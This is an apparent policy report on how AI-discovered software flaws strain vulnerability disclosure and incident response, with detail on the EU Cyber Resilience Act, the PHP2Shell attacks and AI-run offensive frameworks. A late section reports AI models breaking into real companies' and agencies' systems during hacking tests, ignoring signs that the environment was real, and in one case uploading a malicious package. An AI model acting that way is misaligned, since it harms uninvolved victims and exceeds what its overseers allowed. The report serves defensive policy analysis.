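In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the coming surge of AI-found flaws calls for new rules on which ones the government may keep for offensive operations. Michael Daniel coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House. They note that some flaws were so dangerous that the NSA's own hackers wanted to tell the maker.

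The yearly review shows why the old rules fit badly, because it suits a flaw that nobody else is likely to find. If somebody else has a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw each week, the chance over a year is about 5%. At 2% a week, the rate used earlier to compare Anthropic's deadlines, it is about 65%, and a rival would probably have had the flaw for months by the time the board looked again. Reviewing such flaws every month would cut the chance of a rival finding one between reviews to about 8%.

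The board also reviews flaws case by case. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in 2023, according to the first figures the US intelligence director's office published. Anthropic now reports as many flaws to maintainers in about two days. If the NSA uses AI to find flaws at anything like that rate, the board will need a standing rule for most of them, such as automatic disclosure of any flaw that a commercially available model can find.

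AI may also change how much an agency gains by keeping a flaw secret. If flaws are easy to find, an agency that discloses one can soon replace it, so it gives up less. Later, once AI has helped makers remove most flaws from widely used software, the few that remain could become more valuable to spies, who would press harder to keep them secret. That is a reason to change the rules while flaws are still plentiful.

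Companies considering Gold Eagle mainly need to know whether the NSA could use what they report. The 2017 charter exempts flaws that researchers report to the government for prompt disclosure, which should cover most of what a company sends in. The rules for flaws that Gold Eagle finds itself are less clear. Under Trump's order, the clearinghouse must search for flaws as well as receive them, and the Department of War helps manage it. The government could remove the doubt by promising to send every flaw to the software's maker, whoever found it, and to withhold the details from the NSA's offensive teams until a patch is out. Outsiders would have trouble checking that promise, so an inspector general should audit it and publish the results.

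## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting attacked flaws within 24 hours

Gold Eagle depends on companies that volunteer, but the European Union has made part of the same work compulsory. Since 11 September 2026, Article 14 of the Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, has required companies that sell software or connected devices in the EU to tell a national response team within 24 hours of learning that attackers are using a flaw in one of their products. The duty covers only flaws that attackers have already used, so the thousands that AI finds and nobody exploits should not add to the number of reports.

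### What makers have to report

The Act applies to "products with digital elements", which include baby monitors, smartwatches and apps, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The reporting duty started on 11 September 2026 and covers products already on sale. Most of the Act's rules, such as the security standards a product must meet, start on 11 December 2027.

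Actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents both trigger a report. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. The law, as published by EUR-Lex, defines a severe incident by its actual or possible effects. For example, an intrusion that could let an attacker insert malicious code into a maker's next update would qualify.

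| | Attacked flaw | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware | 24 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Fuller notification | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware | 72 hours after the maker becomes aware |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or workaround is available | One month after the fuller notification |

Article 14 sets no deadline for fixing the flaw, so a manufacturer with neither a fix nor a workaround does not have to file a final report. The national team can ask for progress reports in the meantime.

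The 24 hours start when the maker becomes aware of the attack. The European Commission takes this to mean the point at which a first assessment has made the attack reasonably certain, according to *ENISA Published Step-by-Step Single Reporting Platform Instructions on 31 July 2026* (2026), from the independent guide cyberresilienceact.eu. This gives the maker time to rule out a false alarm, but it also means that a maker that investigates slowly gets a later deadline. The early warning is only an alert, according to the guide, so the maker can file it before knowing all the details.

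Makers don't have to report attacks they knew about before 11 September. They must report any attack they learn of after that date, even if the flaw is years old, according to ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

### Who receives the report

A maker files one report on the Single Reporting Platform, a website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes at the same time to ENISA and to the "CSIRT designated as coordinator", the national team in the country where the maker takes most of its decisions about product security. That team must pass the report on without delay to its counterparts in every other member state where the maker sells the product. It also gives the authorities that enforce product rules the information they need.

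A maker with no base in the EU reports to the response team in the country of the representative who acts for most of its EU products. If it has no representative, it reports in the country of its main importer. If it has no importer either, it uses the country of its main distributor, and failing that, the country with the most users. A maker that chooses the wrong team may have to file again, so it should work out which team to use before an attack.

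### One flaw in four countries

Suppose an Irish firm makes the file-sharing program with the faulty login page and sells it in Ireland, Germany, France and Poland. Most of its customers are German, but its security staff work in Dublin, so it reports to the Irish national team. On Monday a customer sends the firm some suspicious server logs.

- Tuesday 10:00 (hour 0): Engineers reproduce the request in the logs and are reasonably certain that an outsider used it to get in. The clock starts.
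- Tuesday 14:00 (hour 4): The firm files its early warning. The form asks for little more than a title, a summary, the firm's name, the product and its version, and the countries where the firm sells it.
- Tuesday afternoon: The Irish team passes the warning to the German, French and Polish teams. They can start looking for exposed servers, but have little to tell the owners except to disconnect them.
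- Wednesday 10:00 (hour 24): The legal deadline for the early warning passes.
- Thursday 14:00 (hour 52): The platform shows the fuller notification as overdue. This is a mistake, because its counter allows 48 hours from the early warning instead of 72 from awareness.
- Friday 10:00 (hour 72): The fuller notification is due. It describes the flaw, how the attack works, what the firm has done and what customers can do.
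- The next Monday (day 6): The firm releases a patch.
- Two weeks after that (day 20): The final report is due, with the severity, the impact, details of the patch and anything the firm knows about the attacker.

The firm must also tell affected customers about the attack and how to protect themselves. The Act sets no fixed deadline for this, but if the firm is slow, the national teams may tell customers directly where that is proportionate and necessary to limit the harm. This power resembles CERT/CC's threat to publish after 45 days, but the teams can use it much sooner.

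Early reporting helps national teams most when a maker would otherwise have kept quiet until its patch was ready. It would have helped much less in the SharePoint attacks of 2025, because Microsoft announced those publicly within a day of the main wave. Eye Security, a private firm, uncovered the attacks, but outsiders like it cannot yet report through the European platform. The Act lets anyone report a flaw voluntarily, but ENISA has postponed that function to a later, undated release and for now sends researchers to their national team. Organisations that look after open-source software, such as the Apache Software Foundation, have no reporting duty until 11 December 2027. Until then, if attackers exploited another flaw like Log4Shell, makers that build the component into their products would have to report it, but its maintainers would not.

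### The first three months

The platform opened on the day the duty began, according to *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026). Makers had little chance to practise, because ENISA published the list of 27 national teams on 4 September and the platform's address on 10 September, one day before the launch. The site is in English only. Companies' software can't file reports automatically, so a person has to type each one into a web form. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page records an upgrade of the platform to version 1.3 on 4 November.

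No count of reports was public by early November, and no national team appears to have released its own. Every two years, ENISA must prepare a report on trends for the Cooperation Group, where member states work together on cybersecurity. The first is due by September 2028, but Article 17 does not require ENISA to publish it, so the public could wait even longer for a count. ENISA could publish monthly totals by country without revealing anything about a particular flaw.

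VulnCheck's catalogue gives a rough ceiling on flaw reports in the meantime. It gained about 45 attacked flaws a week from July to mid-November. At that rate, the platform would have received about 540 reports in its first 12 weeks if makers had reported every flaw. The true number is probably well below that, because some of these flaws are in open-source projects and others are in products whose makers no longer watch for attacks. Reports of severe incidents would add to the total.

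Even 45 flaws a week, or about 2,340 a year, would be a light load. If the first team spends an hour on each of the three stages, the work takes about 7,000 hours a year, or four people for the whole EU. If every other team spends 15 minutes on each flaw, that takes each team 585 hours a year, about a third of one post.

The short deadlines require more staff than the volume of reports does. A team that must pass on a warning without delay needs somebody available at night and at weekends, and staffing one post around the clock takes about five people. If all 27 teams staffed such a post, they would need 135 people, more than 30 times as many as the first reading requires. Most will presumably use an on-call rota or people who already work shifts.

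A flaw in a shared component could also lead to many reports at once. CISA's Log4j list named about 2,100 vendors. If a tenth of them had filed under the European rules, national teams would have received about 210 reports on one flaw in a few days, all typed by hand and many with the same content. The platform should let a team link such reports so that other teams read the shared details only once.

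### Checking who is filing

To register, a maker's employee signs in with EU Login, the Commission's account system, and names the company. The national team then checks that the person represents it. ENISA advises companies not to register until they have something to report, to spare the teams this work. But a company that follows this advice has to register during the 24 hours it has to report the flaw.

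To avoid delay, the platform accepts up to 20 reports for a company before anyone checks who sent them. That is sensible in an emergency, but it lets a stranger file false reports in a company's name, and AI makes plausible ones easy to write. The curl project has found that a plausible report can take hours to check. ENISA can block accounts that break its terms, but this helps only after someone has read the reports.

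Earlier registration would reduce both problems. If 10,000 companies registered in advance and each check took half an hour, the teams would spend 5,000 hours on checks across 27 countries, or about a year's work for three people. They would then know, before an attack, whom to call at each company.

### Staff and money

Germany has published the clearest figures on staffing and cost. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Durchführung der Verordnung (EU) 2024/2847* (2026), the government's bill to carry out the Act, would give the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) 141 permanent new posts by 2029. Running costs would be about €20.5 million a year, including €8.1 million in non-staff costs, mainly for outside contractors. A further one-off €10 million would go mostly to a laboratory where companies can test their products against the rules.

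These posts cover all the BSI's duties under the Act, and the bill's summary gives no separate figure for handling reports. Most of the new staff will probably check products, because the bill attributes the rising cost to the growing number of products on the market. Germany has a little under a fifth of the EU's population, so if every country hired in proportion, the EU would need about 760 people. Small countries would need more than their share because each has to perform the same tasks. The German government kept the checks in one office partly because the other authorities would need years to build the expertise, and it thought they could hardly do so given the shortage of IT specialists.

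The same office will therefore receive a company's report, check its products and impose fines. American banks fear this combination from Gold Eagle, and Britain's NCSC avoids it by not being a regulator. Under the Act, reporting a flaw cannot by itself increase a company's liability, but the flaw may still lead to an investigation. The German bill would introduce its procedure for fines only on 11 December 2027. Until then, compliance with the reporting duty in Germany seems to depend largely on companies' goodwill.

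ENISA runs the platform and a helpdesk and processes the reports. It is a small agency, with a little over 100 staff and a budget of less than €30 million in 2025. The European Commission reports that ENISA hired a contractor through a public tender to help build the platform. ENISA's workload will grow when voluntary reports arrive, because those may concern any flaw, including the thousands on Anthropic's list, whether or not anyone has attacked it. The Act lets national teams handle compulsory reports first. ENISA should set limits on bulk submissions before it opens the voluntary form.

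### A store of unpatched flaws

Manufacturers often have to report a flaw before they have a patch, so the reporting platform collects descriptions of unpatched flaws that attackers are already using. cyberresilienceact.eu warns that a leak would turn the platform into a "shopping list for attackers". In October 2023, while the law was still a draft, about 50 security specialists also objected in an open letter that governments could use the reports for spying, and asked for an explicit ban on doing so.

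The platform should hold few unpatched flaws at any one time. Google counted 90 zero-days in 2025. If makers had reported all of them on the first day of an attack and taken three weeks to release a patch, the platform would have held about five unpatched flaws on an average day. By comparison, Anthropic's list of reported but unpatched flaws had more than 4,400 entries in November. Each of the five would be more dangerous, though, because somebody already has a working attack for it.

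However, a report on a product sold throughout the EU reaches 27 national teams and ENISA. If each of the 28 had a 1% chance of a serious break-in every year, the chance of at least one break-in a year would be about 25%. The European Commission, whose login system the platform depends on, was attacked in October 2026. ENISA ran security tests with national teams and others before the launch. AISLE (2026), the start-up whose AI system found the OpenSSL flaws, announced that it had reviewed the platform's code and would continue to do so.

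The law also limits who sees a sensitive report. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) sets out when the first team may delay sending a report to the others:

- The maker expects to have a fix or workaround within 72 hours.
- The report contains enough information to build an attack.
- A partial report is enough for the other teams to protect their countries.
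- The team is already coordinating a private disclosure, and the parties have not agreed to publish.

All four reasons also require that the risk of sharing outweigh the benefit and that ordinary limits on handling be too weak to contain the risk. The second reason was written for rare cases in which even an unskilled attacker could use the report without further research. AI could make such cases common, because an attacker with a model like Claude Mythos Preview may need very little from a report to build an exploit. If teams apply the test literally, they could withhold most reports until a patch is out, when the warning is least useful. It would be better to use the third reason and immediately send a short version that names the product, the exposed feature and a way to block the attack.

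A team may also withhold reports from a particular counterpart that has suffered a break-in or seems unable to keep secrets. The Commission gives "serious resource constraints" as one possible sign of this. A country that underfunds its team could therefore receive warnings late, leaving its companies exposed for longer. The excluded team can regain access by showing that it has fixed the shortcomings.

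None of these delays applies to ENISA. Only a maker can restrict what ENISA sees, by marking its 72-hour notification in one of three exceptional cases: attackers have used the flaw in only one member state, sharing would harm that state's essential interests, or sharing would itself create an imminent high risk. ENISA then learns only that a report exists and general information about the product and the exploit. If ENISA sees a danger to the whole market, it can recommend, but not order, that the national team release the rest.

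The "essential interests" case leaves the most room for spying. A government could press a domestic company to mark the box, and the details would then stay with that country's own team. Articles 14 to 17, which govern the reports, do not forbid states from using the reports for intelligence work. The NCSC's conflict between defence and spying can arise in any country whose response team works closely with its intelligence services. The EU could reduce suspicion by adding the ban that the specialists asked for and by logging everyone who opens a report, with the log open to inspection by an outside auditor.

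### China's 48-hour rule

China adopted a broader duty five years earlier, which also covers flaws that nobody has attacked. Its rules on security flaws in network products, in force since 1 September 2021, give makers 48 hours to report a flaw to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. They also forbid sharing details of unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

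After an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported the Log4Shell flaw to Apache, the ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. The engineer was right to report to Apache first, since only its volunteers could write the patch. A researcher who expects such a penalty has a reason to tell the state early, and possibly to avoid foreign projects.

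The EU's reports are much less useful for spying than China's, mainly because they cover flaws that are already being attacked. The maker knows about such a flaw, some victims probably do too, and a patch should follow soon, though an intelligence service could still exploit the flaw in the days before the patch. China's rule also covers flaws that nobody has attacked, which give an intelligence service a new way in that its targets are not looking for. If AI companies had to report everything they found under a rule like China's, the state would receive thousands of unpatched flaws a year.

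The comparison also matters for the platform's next release, when voluntary reporting opens and Europe starts to collect reports of flaws that nobody has attacked. ENISA could avoid the problem by storing only the maker's name and a case number in the shared system until a patch exists.

### CERT-EU's AI testing system

CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions, isn't among the recipients the Act names, so it probably depends on ENISA or the national teams for these warnings. It has also worked on finding flaws itself. In the weeks before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, CERT-EU's AI team built and tested a system that imitates a professional penetration test, in which hired hackers attack a client's software to find weaknesses.

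The system uses several AI agents, each specialising in one class of flaw. They survey the target, read its source code, look for flaws, and try to exploit them on a running copy. The agents choose their own steps and record discoveries in a shared store so that others can build on them. For each confirmed flaw, the system writes a patch and can submit it to the project for review. CERT-EU used publicly available models and concludes that any well-funded attacker could build something similar.

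CERT-EU reports that the system consistently finds real, exploitable flaws in production-quality software, and that it sent them all to the maintainers privately. The system can also combine flaws of different types, which ordinary scanners cannot do. But CERT-EU does not say how many flaws the system found, how many reports were false alarms or how long the checking took. Another response body would need those figures before copying the idea.

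CERT-EU warns that models report flaws that don't exist, misjudge severity and propose patches that cause new faults. Staff therefore still have to confirm each finding, review and test each fix, and decide whether to run an exploit and when to disclose a flaw. If one scan of an application produces 20 findings and each takes two hours to check, that is a full week's work for one person. At that rate, scanning ten applications a week would take ten people unless there were fewer false alarms.

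The system saves the most labour in the initial search for vulnerabilities, which used to limit how much software a small team could test. CERT-EU got its best results when specialists worked together. Intelligence analysts described how real attackers behave, testers turned that into tasks for the agents, and incident responders wrote detection rules based on what the agents did. Those rules help catch intruders later, but people still have to investigate the alerts, and during an attack the same few responders would have to do that as well as write the rules.

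## Autumn 2026: attacked PHP flaws and AI-run intrusions

CERT-EU could choose which software its AI agents attacked and when, but response bodies had no such choice in October 2026, when attackers were trying to exploit two new flaws in PHP, the software behind most websites. An AI model had helped to find at least one of the flaws. The attacks succeeded far less often than officials had feared. Meanwhile, Britain's NCSC was seeing more AI-run attacks on old weaknesses, including some that no patch can fix.

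### Two flaws in PHP

PHP is a free programming language that web servers use to build pages. By some estimates, more than 70% of websites run on it, including those made with the publishing systems WordPress and Drupal. Researchers call the two flaws PHP2Shell. CVE-2026-109618 corrupts a server's memory, and CVE-2026-109619 involves outdated information that PHP keeps about a request. An attacker who exploits them can run code on the server without a password, and each scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. According to *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now* (gHale, 2026), CISA warned that they affected every PHP installation that answers web requests.

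According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security firm Calif found one flaw using OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz, a Google-owned security company, independently found both. *Patch the Planet* is named after the OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to its restricted security models. Krazit's *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (2026) cites the PHP Foundation for a slightly different account, in which Calif found both flaws in August and Wiz helped verify them. If OpenAI's version is right, two firms found the same flaw at around the same time.

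PHP's maintainers wrote the fixes while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others prepared protections. The rest of the case fits into about two weeks:

- 17 October: Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches came out, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
- 20 October: The PHP project warned that emergency patches were on the way, as eSecurity Planet's *PHP Warns of Two Critical Flaws as Emergency Patches Near* (2026) reported.
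- 21 October: PHP released fixed versions of four branches of the language. CISA told organisations to update immediately and said it had not yet seen any exploitation.
- 23 and 24 October: An attacker broke into about two dozen firewalls, the devices that filter traffic at the edge of a network.
- 26 October: CISA added both flaws to its KEV catalogue.
- 29 October: The deadline for federal agencies fell.

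The coalition had meant to announce the flaws and release the patches together, but details leaked first, according to *5 Things To Know About ‘Critical’ PHP Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026). Preparations had lasted two months and involved several companies, which made a leak fairly likely. In 2025, the React team limited this risk by bringing in the hosting firms only two days before it published.

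OpenAI has since proposed a five-stage plan, based on the PHP case, for handling AI-found flaws, in which the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*). National response bodies should ask maintainers for a day's notice before a fix is released. The response bodies would need only the product's name, the severity and the release time to draft their advice and arrange staff for that day, so telling them would add little risk of a leak.

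### The warnings and the deadline

*Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reports that security agencies advised organisations to patch at once or take their systems offline. CISA's advisory linked to guidance from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and others. Dozens of governments and businesses took websites down. InfoQ describes administrators spending the day finding out whether they ran PHP, where to get the update and how to tell that it had been installed. Log4Shell raised the same questions, and one national team could have answered the last two for everybody.

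Patching went quickly. By 27 October, more than 10 million of 42 million internet-facing PHP services had the update, according to a Censys count reported in Greig (2026), *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts*. That is about a quarter in six days, whereas organisations took a median of 43 days to fix an exploited flaw completely in 2025. Large hosting companies may explain much of the difference, since each can update many sites at once. The remaining services will take longer to patch, because millions of sites run versions of PHP so old that their owners probably cannot update them.

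CISA's three-day deadline for federal agencies followed the schedule in Directive 26-04, which was not yet compulsory. The three days could have started earlier if CISA had had data from several security companies, which saw attempted attacks before the patches came out (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*). CISA's rules count such attempts as exploitation. If it had used that data to list the flaws on 21 October, agencies would have had until 24 October. The actual deadline came five days after most of the firewall break-ins.

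An earlier deadline would not have protected the firewalls either. They ran PHP 8.0, an old branch that was not among the four branches updated on 21 October, so their owners depended on the firewall's maker for a fix. An agency that patched its web servers on the first day could still have had a vulnerable firewall in front of them. A response body's advisory therefore needs to list products that contain PHP, as CISA and the Dutch team did for Log4j in 2021.

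### What the attackers achieved

For several days nobody could show a successful attack. Kelly reported that a working exploit had appeared online, but experts quoted by Greig doubted that the public code was good enough for mass attacks. Sophos and Palo Alto Networks each announced successful exploitation and then withdrew the claim. Researchers at the AI company Perplexity then confirmed that an attacker had run code on their decoy servers (Jones, 2026, *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws*). GreyNoise, a company that monitors attacks across the internet, counted at least six successful attacks by 29 October, some of which may also have been against decoys.

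Dream, an Israeli security firm, reported the only known campaign against real victims. The attacker started with about 19,000 firewalls reachable from the internet. The software version was visible on about 5,000 of them. The attacker kept only those in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea that ran a suitable version, which left 240 targets. An automated program then worked through the list. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) reports 25 break-ins, three of them in one US government-affiliated environment. Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reports 24, two of them in that environment. By either count, the attacker broke into about one target in ten.

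Palo Alto Networks later confirmed attacks on a small number of its customers' firewalls (Jones, 2026, *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell*). The PHP flaws did not give the attacker full control of the devices, so the attacker combined them with a Linux kernel flaw that had been public since May. CISA added the Linux flaw to its catalogue on 28 October, after the break-ins.

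In Greig's account, the attacker only left a way to return on 22 of the 24 firewalls, but did much more on the other two. One of those two crashed and never came back online, and Dream thinks the attacker probably still had access to the organisation's internal network, along with a full list of its users and groups. As with SharePoint, the update would not remove the intruder, so somebody has to inspect each device.

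That work is small in total. At the rate assumed earlier for federal triage (three people for three days per firewall), 25 firewalls would take 1,800 hours, or a year's work for one person. The government-affiliated network would take longer, because the attacker reached the system that controls its accounts.

Warning the owners in time would have been harder. Calling all 240 in the two days when most of the break-ins took place would have taken 15 people, at an hour per owner. The callers would also have needed to know which owners to call, and Dream reconstructed the selection only afterwards.

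### Was the alarm too loud?

Attackers had not compromised any WordPress site by 30 October, although more than 22 million exposed installations were potentially vulnerable (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress*). Many of the websites that went offline were probably in little danger that week. The security industry drew criticism for warnings that were slow to come true.

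The advice was still reasonable on 21 October, when attackers were already trying the flaws and nobody knew how good their code was. Officials could have handled the days that followed better. CISA declined to tell reporters what kind of exploitation it had seen, and the catalogue does not separate attempts from successes. If it did, administrators who had taken sites down could judge when to bring them back. Advice to go offline should also come with a review date, because each day offline harms the site's owner even if no attack comes.

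Dozens of experts had predicted that most attacks would need an exploit tailored to one product, and Dream's attacker had built one for the firewalls. The work of tailoring exploits probably limited the damage in October, but AI could greatly reduce that work. The first nine days therefore offer WordPress owners little reassurance.

### Old weaknesses and AI-run tools

On 24 November the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It blamed agentic offensive frameworks, programs that let an AI model run hacking tools and choose the next step itself. Developers originally built them for red teams, specialists who attack an organisation, with its permission, to find its weaknesses. Attackers now use them with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones.

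The frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly, learn from each failure at once and cost little to run. The NCSC adds that the weaknesses they exploit are not new, and that a typical attacker could already get the tools the AI runs. The frameworks can take minutes to find a login key left in the wrong place, which might once have gone unnoticed for years. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

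Most of the systems that response bodies have been expanding do not cover that kind of weakness. A forgotten key in one company's system has no CVE number, because it is one owner's mistake rather than a product defect. It will never appear in the KEV catalogue, and no patching deadline covers it. More analysts for the NVD or Gold Eagle would not help. Attacks of this kind add to the work of finding exposed systems and helping victims, but add little to the work of receiving reports and publishing identifiers.

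For now, network owners can easily detect the frameworks because they make many attempts in a short time, although the NCSC warns that future versions may be quieter. A national team could write the detection rules once and give them to every organisation. A small organisation would still need someone to read the alerts, including overnight, because the frameworks also run at night.

The NCSC named six frameworks and said that the individual tools in use change over time. The framework attracting the most attention was reportedly used in an attack that compromised the European Commission in October. The FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the same tool. On 5 December the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*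 (2026).

The best figures come from Japan, where the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, up from fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about 52 a day instead of fewer than seven. If each report takes an hour to read and follow up, the October pace would occupy about 11 people full time, compared with one or two in the spring. Break-ins may have risen less steeply than reports, because an intrusion at one shared supplier can lead many of its customers to file.

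### How firmly the evidence points to AI

AI's role is clear in some of these events and a guess in others. The table lists the counts separately from the reasons for linking them to AI.

| Event | What was counted | Grounds for linking it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the PHP flaws | Two flaws | OpenAI names the model that Calif used for one |
| Firewall break-ins | 24 or 25 devices | AI tools on the attacker's systems, and the style of the code |
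| UK attacks since September | No published figure | The NCSC's judgement from reported incidents |
| Japanese breach reports | 830 in 16 days | Many are thought to involve AI |
| Attack on the European Commission | One incident | Reported use of a known framework |

Dream's researchers found that the attacker in the firewall case had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and held keys for an AI-driven hacking platform set up to use the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. Nearly 40 scripts also had the consistency and comment style typical of AI-written code. A programming assistant on a programmer's computer proves little by itself, but the evidence as a whole makes it likely that AI helped write the tools. It doesn't show that AI chose the targets or ran the attack.

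Dream also cites the Chinese models, Chinese-language text and other Chinese tools as evidence that the attacker was Chinese. Anybody can use DeepSeek or Kimi, so the models are weak evidence. Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at the security firm Expel, offered some independent support, saying the campaign resembled the work of a Chinese group known for attacking firewalls and similar devices.

Japan's figure is reliable, but its cause is uncertain. In Britain, the NCSC is well placed to recognise AI-run attacks, because its staff handle incidents and the frameworks generate a lot of detectable activity. But it gave no figure, so readers can't tell whether "marked" means a tenth more attacks or three times as many. It would also miss most quiet uses of AI, such as writing a better phishing email. Response bodies could improve the evidence with little effort by adding a question to their incident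 forms about whether investigators confirmed, suspected or ruled out the use of AI, and on what grounds. Monthly totals would then show whether AI-run attacks are adding to older kinds of attack or replacing them.

The NCSC's forecasts go further than its observations. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, spoke in November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) also quotes the NCSC's assessment of the period to 2028, in which the centre expects attackers to care less about losing access to a network because AI will make it easy to get back in. If so, removing an intruder will achieve less than it does now, and responders will return to the same victims more often unless they also fix the weakness that let the intruder in.

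### What the strongest models did in a test

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses simulated company networks to measure how far a model can get without help. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026), it reported that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every run they completed. The models had to do original security research because the network was hardened and had no planted way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

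Progress had been very fast. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a much easier network, which was small and weakly defended. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that helped find the PHP flaw, never beat the hardest one. Evidently, a model can find a serious flaw in widely used code without being able to take over a defended company from start to finish.

Three conditions made the December test easier than a real attack:

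- The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, which an ordinary customer cannot do.
- A mistake in the setup gave the models more initial access than intended.
- Nobody was defending the network while the models worked.

The last condition probably matters most for response bodies. The NCSC describes today's AI-run attacks as noisy, and a team that noticed one could disconnect a machine or cancel a stolen password before the attacker got further. The test cannot show how often that would happen. It does resemble conditions at many small organisations overnight, when alarms may work but nobody is monitoring them.

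The attackers that the NCSC has seen use cheaper models, so the result is better evidence of the capabilities they may have later than of those used in the autumn's incidents. The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate the cyber risk of both models as "Critical". In the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, also from December, Peter Haigh argues that the progress of the leading models changes the risk for every organisation.

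The low price could also help defenders. At $168 a run, a response body could test 1,000 willing organisations for about $168,000 in computing. Staff would cost far more. If they needed a week to check each organisation's findings and explain them to the owner, the programme would take 40,000 hours, or about 22 people for a year. They would find forgotten keys and other weaknesses that no catalogue lists. The body would first need the developer's permission to run a model without some of its safeguards.

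### When an AI company's own agent breaks in

In 2026 response bodies also encountered intrusions by AI systems whose owners were not hostile. Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where programmers could have downloaded it.

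Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) blames the models as well as the faulty setup. The models had evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it and carried on recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the company intends, but found no attempt at concealment. The assessment covers four cases, which do not include another that UK government testers reported.

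Other companies had the same problem. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during testing, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) reported similar cases at Google. In September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed data from the US Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission, and had tried to hack the Education Department's website.

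After the companies' public disclosures, the European Commission had by mid-October asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned formal investigations, possibly starting that month. These inquiries concern how the companies run their tests, but a victim more urgently needs to learn within hours that an AI agent has been in its network and what the agent did there.

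Europe's new reporting law, the Cyber Resilience Act, does not clearly meet that need. It requires a software maker to report a flaw once a "malicious actor" has used it, and a company whose test escaped by accident may not count as one. The software maker may also know nothing about the test.

Only about ten cases are known, so they add almost nothing to the total workload. The main problem is confusion, because the break-in looks to the victim like the work of a criminal or a foreign spy, and investigators could spend days looking for a motive and a backdoor. The AI company should be able to settle both questions from its records of what the agent did. If each inquiry would otherwise take the 72 hours assumed for a federal triage, getting those records promptly could save most of that time.

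Before the next accident, each AI company could give the national teams a phone number staffed at all hours and a list of the internet addresses its tests use. A responder who finds one of those addresses in a victim's logs could then identify the intruder with one call. A company that discovers its AI system has escaped a test should also tell the victim and the national team that day, without waiting for them to call. The same should apply to government testers, since the UK's have had an incident of their own.

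## The UK's National Cyber Security Centre: how many incidents a team can handle

Having a phone number to call at each AI company would shorten some investigations, but the responders making those calls already have other incidents to handle. The NCSC publishes each year how many attacks people reported to it, how many its incident team helped with, and how many it considered nationally significant. The latest figures end on 31 August 2026, so they show the team's workload just before the autumn's rise in AI-assisted attacks.

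### Three years of counts

The NCSC and the police grade incidents on a shared scale. Category 1 is a national emergency, and category 2, "highly significant", covers serious harm to central government, essential services, the economy or a large part of the population. Incidents in the top three categories count as nationally significant.

The table's 2024 figures come from TechRadar's *UK is being hit by more cyberattacks than ever before, NCSC warns*, the 2025 figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*.

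| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents supported | Share of reports | Nationally significant | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 22% | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 25% | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 18% | 80 | 24% |

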